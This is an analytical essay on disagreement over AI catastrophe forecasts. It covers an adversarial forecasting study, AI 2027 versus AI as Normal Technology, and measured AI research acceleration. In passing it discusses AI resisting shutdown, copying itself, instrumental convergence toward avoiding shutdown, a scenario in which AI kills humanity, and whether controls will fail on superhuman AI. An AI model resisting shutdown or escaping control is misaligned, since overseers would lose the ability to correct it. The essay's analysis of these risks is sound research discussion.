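Yael and Blake can expect to converge, even though neither can expect their own estimate to move, because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Yael's estimate would be 30.5% if the evaluators find the abilities and 19.4% if they don't. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, these average out to 22.9%, which implies no convergence. But Blake thinks the finding is less likely, and so expects Yael to end up at about 21.1% on average. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from Blake's expectation that Yael will be reassured. If the evaluators do find the abilities, the two will disagree more than before.

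Blake is unusually unmoved by such a finding. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of the finding, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time, or expected governments to respond.

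The question would be more useful to an undecided reader than to either side. A reader who trusts the two groups equally would put the risk at about 12%. The concerned group's median probability for the finding is 25 times the skeptics', so the finding should raise the reader's trust in the concerned group to 96% and their estimate of the risk to about 24%. If there is no such finding by the end of 2030, the estimate should fall to about 10%. This assumes that whoever is right about the abilities is also right about where they lead. One skeptic rejected that assumption, arguing that the abilities might be weak, that the question does not require an AI to harm anyone, and that people would respond by strengthening safeguards.

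The evidence from 2026 bears on the question only indirectly. A model that can complete three-hour software tasks, as METR reported in May, is better placed than earlier ones to copy itself or earn money, but METR's test does not measure whether it could resist being shut down. These three abilities may also arrive years apart. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one of the criteria was much harder than the rest for models that need specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. A model with only two of the abilities would leave the question unanswered, because evaluators must find all three.

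### Why growth and most milestones mattered little

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, including many of the milestones that people usually argue about. The table gives each group's median probability for eight of the events they considered. It also gives the median value, to each group's members, of learning whether the event will happen, as a share of the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

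| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Worth to concerned | Worth to skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
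| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Economic growth was a weak crux for two reasons. Growth of 4% a year would not be very surprising, since the American economy grew that fast in the late 1990s. Participants also disagreed about what rapid growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the study's 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four equally worried. Some took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

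Questions about AI milestones had a similar weakness. Both groups expected AI to become good at coding, so success there would be little evidence for either side. The mathematics question covered the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets its terms. The skeptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the result favors their forecasts by 2 to 1. But the median skeptic had expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% after such a success, and the median concerned participant at 20%, so by their own estimates it would have little bearing on their disagreement.

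The question about required testing gives an even clearer reason not to judge by track records alone. The concerned group put the chance of a yes at 80% and the skeptics put it at 10%, so a yes would favor the concerned group's forecast by 8 to 1 and a no would favor the skeptics' by 4.5 to 1. Yet the median participant in each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe.

The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates would ignore such a change, which made it the most divisive question in the study. The researchers would probably not halve their estimates, in which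 case the concerned group would become more worried and the skeptics would not change their views.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
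|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each row is a separate median. Both groups saw a substantial chance of disaster, about 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics, but the skeptics thought it would probably come later. Both also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never".

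The skeptics explained the long delay by saying the last few percent of tasks might matter most, as they have for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. These claims can eventually be tested, though mostly after 2030.

Part of the agreement comes from the choice of outcomes, since a world of miserable people is very different from one with no people. The groups still differed enormously about extinction, with the concerned group giving a median probability of 12% that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100 and the skeptics about 0.02%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary otherwise sided with the concerned group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general and found the focus on extinction misleading.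 Some disputes of this kind are about definitions. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasting questions can help with the factual and causal premises, but people have to agree on definitions before anyone can score a forecast.

### No good tests, or the wrong ones

The weak results might mean that no good test exists. Seven years is a small part of the time until 2100, and people with rival forecasts about AI also found few near-term disagreements at a 2025 workshop. But a single question can bring together people who disagree a lot, as examples from Rosenberg and colleagues show, even though they argue that this is unlikely because such people would already disagree less. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive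 growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree now because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%, and in 2030 they will agree almost completely. A good test is possible whenever people disagree about what will happen but agree about what it would imply about the risk, though the participants often disagreed about both.

There is also good evidence that the study asked some of the wrong questions, or worded them badly. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown. But a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of it had no informational value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on what counted as one.

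Answers given in ten minutes were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or more costly than the first. The median concerned participant initially put the chance of catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. People are also poor judges of what will change their minds. Several concerned participants did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but then lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started to pay attention.

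It would take 13 independent questions as good as the METR one, each removing 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, to cut the disagreement in half. In practice the questions would overlap, since a model that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AIs. The study did not measure how participants would react to several surprises at once.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method that has experts produce simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the answer to one forecasting question changes the probabilities of others. One question in such a tree could be whether evaluators find that a model can copy itself, and the next could be whether governments then restrict such models. This could help the concerned participant who thought that the METR finding would both bring danger closer and improve the response, but could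 not say how the two would balance. The online post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people could also put their own probabilities into the structure of someone else's reasoning. If two people did this with the same argument for catastrophe, they could see at which step they disagree.

### How far to trust a long argument

Better questions may still not be enough to change minds, because the two groups disagreed about what kind of argument deserves trust. The skeptics doubted that anyone could predict the future by reasoning through many theoretical steps, and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. The concerned group gave such reasoning more weight and thought that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim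 was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on flourishing beside something much smarter.

One participant noticed that the two sides multiply probabilities in opposite directions. A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are six, each with an 80% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A concerned participant lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With the same six figures, the chance of survival is 26%, so the chance of extinction is 74%. The arithmetic doesn't determine which list to start from, and both calculations assume the steps are independent.

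The two groups also reacted very differently to possible theoretical progress. One question asked whether researchers would find a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work in principle. The median probability was 5% in both groups. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and leave the skeptics' at 0.1%. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the skeptics' forecast had little room to fall and the concerned group was to choose the experts who would judge the solution.

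Distrust of theory does not by itself justify a forecast as low as the skeptics'. In the formula that Ord and colleagues use, doubt about an argument reduces its weight without making it zero. Suppose catastrophe is 60% likely if the argument about AI is sound. Someone who forecasts 0.12% can then give the argument at most a 0.2% chance of being sound, which is a very confident judgment for someone who distrusts theories about the future. A skeptic can avoid this by arguing, as many did, that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill everyone by 2100, but that is a specific claim about AI, and evidence can count against it.

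Rosenberg and colleagues published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its title, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, mentions the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of the "potential and pitfalls" in the original report's title. In the original report, they also proposed investigating whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts than people who don't. Researchers could test this using arguments about many other subjects, including old arguments whose outcomes are known.

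## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario, with specific dates, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Twelve days after it appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected people to adopt it gradually, over decades. Both groups nonetheless predict much the same events for the next few years, so near-term forecasting records are a poor way to choose between them.

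### A story with dates and an essay without them

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They thought most claims about the future were too vague, so they gave dates and numbers, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. In their story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are especially good at AI research. The agents take over the company's programming and then the rest of its research, and superintelligence arrives within the year. The story has two endings. In one, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers. In the other, people slow the race and survive.

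*AI 2027* puts superintelligence in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year, but they thought it would probably take longer. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. They argue that better models do little to speed up the last two stages. When Kokotajlo's group asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could lead to very different futures.

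Kokotajlo's group therefore took the greater risk of being proved wrong. That makes their story easier to check, but no more likely to be true. The same applies to the promises in Yudkowsky's fable about the fund.

### The grades for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed each numerical result as a pace. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and $500 billion in October. The rise took about two months in the story and about six in reality, which is a pace of roughly a third.

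| | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. For instance, AI agents for everyday tasks appeared in 2025 but were unreliable and not widely used, as the story had predicted.

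The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want these to dominate, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. They summarized each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The plain average of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. If the seven predictions about computing power were all at 100% of the predicted pace, the other eight would have to average 53% to produce that 75%.

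The choice changes the forecast a good deal. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after it. Dividing those figures by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
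| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their own version of the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

The authors had expected roughly this, a pace below 100%. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they later wrote with their opponents, gives the median dates they held when the story came out for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's was 2028, while Lifland's and that of a third author, Thomas Larsen, were 2031. If the story takes about two and a half years to reach strong AGI, a date three years away implies a pace of about 80% and one six years away about 40%, and the measured 65% lies between them.

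### Grading one's own forecast

People who grade their own forecasts decide what they predicted as well as whether it came true. AI 2027 predicted how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate would grow. Actual growth was 1.04 times the pace of the curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo say their model implied, but 0.66 times the pace of the graph they published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so a strict grader would use the lower figure.

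Some of the wording also left room for judgment. In the story, late 2025 had no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst seems to contradict this, but a footnote had excluded behavior that users deliberately prompted, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were unsure how far that exclusion applied. A reader complained that the story described companies as updating their models "frequently" but didn't specify how often. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed the error in the graph, published their grades in a spreadsheet, and preferred an average that made their story look less accurate, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously.

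Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. This is a serious objection because everything later in the story depends on that speed-up.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) judged the story more favorably. Its forecasters had contributed to the original timelines but had expected slower progress, so they were only partly outsiders. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. This closely matches Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, an ability Anthropic attributed to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Another match is much looser. In the story, people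 sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs in 2027, while in reality the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms. Anyone who accepts matches this loose can find confirmation in almost any news, as Adler's followers did in Vienna. The FutureSearch forecaster admitted that a story is hard to score, and moved the date for AI that outperforms the best programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

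### From the grades to the ending

AI 2027 has two endings that follow from the same events in 2025, so even perfect grades on its predictions for that year would not favor one ending over the other. The grades are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the catastrophe also requires that AI acquire goals its makers did not intend and that people fail to stop it.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is a reason for some caution about that last step. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, another story with dated events. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* depends on how companies and governments respond to danger, which is closer to the kind of prediction he mostly got wrong.

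Many of AI 2027's successful predictions also fit the rival theory in "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect agents to be unreliable and little used. Other successes were hardly predictions. AI 2027 describes companies training models to follow a written list of principles, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was already happening when they published it.

### Two days without a disagreement

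In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher. For two days they looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the camps had in common, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan also signed. *Asterisk* published it in November 2025, with these forecasts among others:

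- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 most people will still have jobs, and AIs will not be able to discover new science independently.

The first two forecasts can hardly turn out wrong, because they are only claims that something is possible. The two sides disagree more about the third than its wording shows. Kokotajlo's group accepted it "only barely", while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon. Suppose Kokotajlo gave strong AGI by then a 45% chance and Narayanan gave it 5%. Both could agree to "probably not", yet its arrival would favor Kokotajlo's forecast by 9 to 1, while its absence would favor Narayanan's by only 1.7 to 1. The workshop participants might have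 found more disagreement if they had compared numbers.

### The forecast about new science

The fourth forecast was in doubt within a year. By August 2026 OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten open questions in mathematics, and in September the company produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematics counts as science, and an AI counts as independent when people choose the problem but it finds the solution, the forecast failed more than two years before its deadline.

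Its authors could reply that they meant an AI that picks its own questions and tests its answers by experiment. Some evidence suggests that AI still does this badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. But the statement defined neither "independently" nor "new science", and most people who read it in 2025 would surely have taken a solution to Navier–Stokes as a counterexample.

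Both camps signed the forecast, so its failure is weak evidence about which of them is right. If each gave AI a 10% chance of making such discoveries by early 2029, the likelihood ratio is 1. If Kokotajlo's group privately gave it 20% instead, the ratio is 2 in their favor, or one bit of evidence. But the failure counts against both camps' judgment of how fast AI is improving. It also shows that agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast especially safe. Both camps had watched the same models and read the same benchmark results, so they could easily make the same mistake.

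The error was in the direction of faster progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected in advance the inference that this favors Kokotajlo's group. They wrote in their 2025 guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow rapidly. They also told readers not to be won over by disappointment with GPT-5, which seemed to help their case. This is consistent, but it means the most frequent and best-measured evidence about AI can neither support their theory nor count much against it.

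### Theories that agree until late

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, identifies recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and expects this loop to produce far more capable models. It expects progress to keep accelerating without a sudden jump, and such progress can look ordinary for a long time.

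Suppose that under one theory, some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. Under a rival theory, the first doubling also takes a year, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Years from now | Steady doubling | Ever-faster doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 96 |
| 8 | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 9 | 512 | about 3.8 million |

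A 10% measurement error would hide the difference for the first two years. The faster curve becomes infinite by year ten, so no real process could follow it all the way, but the theories' predictions would differ greatly well before then. Forecasters face this problem with METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should curve upward in this way, and that the answer can lead to vastly different predictions.

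The late divergence also leaves little time to act on the evidence. In *AI 2027*, less than a year passes between fully automated coding and superintelligence. If the faster theory is right, someone who waits for the two forecasts to diverge before choosing a policy may have only months to carry it out.

The camps even disagree about how quickly AI has already spread. To show that it spreads quickly, Kokotajlo's group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They observed that each side seemed to grow more certain as evidence accumulated. A near-term prediction about adoption cannot settle much between the camps if they would measure the outcome differently.

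### The acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct test of the mechanism is to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

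In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI.

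Their estimates had already moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising in both directions is healthy, but such large changes within a few months suggest that the estimates depend heavily on the latest data.

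The latest data are uncertain too. Lorica reports that the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. AI's 80% share would then be about 1.3, well short of 1.7. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

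In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A result that unlikely should make the group doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose a report like METR's was 60% likely to appear if the speed-up was that large and 10% likely if it was smaller. Someone who began at 4% should end at 20%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence that could justify going higher, such as surveys of researchers and a chart from Anthropic showing how much of the company's research work AI can do. But one of their methods kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which comes close to treating it as certain.

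Other reactions varied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once bet on gradual progress, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the findings with a threshold that Anthropic had set in its safety policy in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic finds or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic set the threshold beforehand, it could not have chosen it to fit the result.

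### What would show each side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor have named several things that would count against their view. They wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. In the joint statement they accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By July 2026, several AI models had roughly matched superforecasters on one benchmark without outperforming them, which weakens the forecasting prediction but does not refute it.

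Kokotajlo's group has mostly named indicators to watch, without saying which results would prove them wrong. AI 2027 implied that by the end of 2026, a leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion and have $55 billion in annualized revenue, and AI would be able to complete three-week software tasks 80% of the time. In May, METR's figure for task length at that success rate was about three hours. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would reach only about 12 hours by the end of the year, a tenth of the 120 hours in three 40-hour weeks. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had warned that long tasks would become hard to measure, and that by the end of 2026 nobody would probably know whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

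Some outcomes would not clearly fit either account. One reader of the joint statement asked about a world in which AI does 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while people still supply the original ideas. Research would go faster, but AI could not improve itself without people. The two camps would need to say in advance which account that outcome would support.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published an updated position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on November 10, 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues announced their new dates. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, so that safety does not depend only on aligning AI. They also now treat recursive self-improvement as something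 to measure, though a year earlier Narayanan and Kapoor had said it was not a crux for them. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

The camps now have the kind of near-term disagreement that the workshop could not find. Both have interpreted Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks. Lifland and colleagues extend its trend to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks will cause no sudden change, because people will still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers. If Lifland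 gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 a 60% chance and Narayanan gave it 5%, its arrival would favor Lifland by 12 to 1, and its absence would favor Narayanan by 2.4 to 1. Either result would be far more informative than all the grades for 2025, provided they agree beforehand on how to recognize such an AI.

That test would still not cover the danger itself. Both camps agree that nobody has solved alignment and that no one should give today's AI control over critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. Kokotajlo's group agrees about weaker systems but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both camps therefore expect tests of those controls on today's models to succeed.
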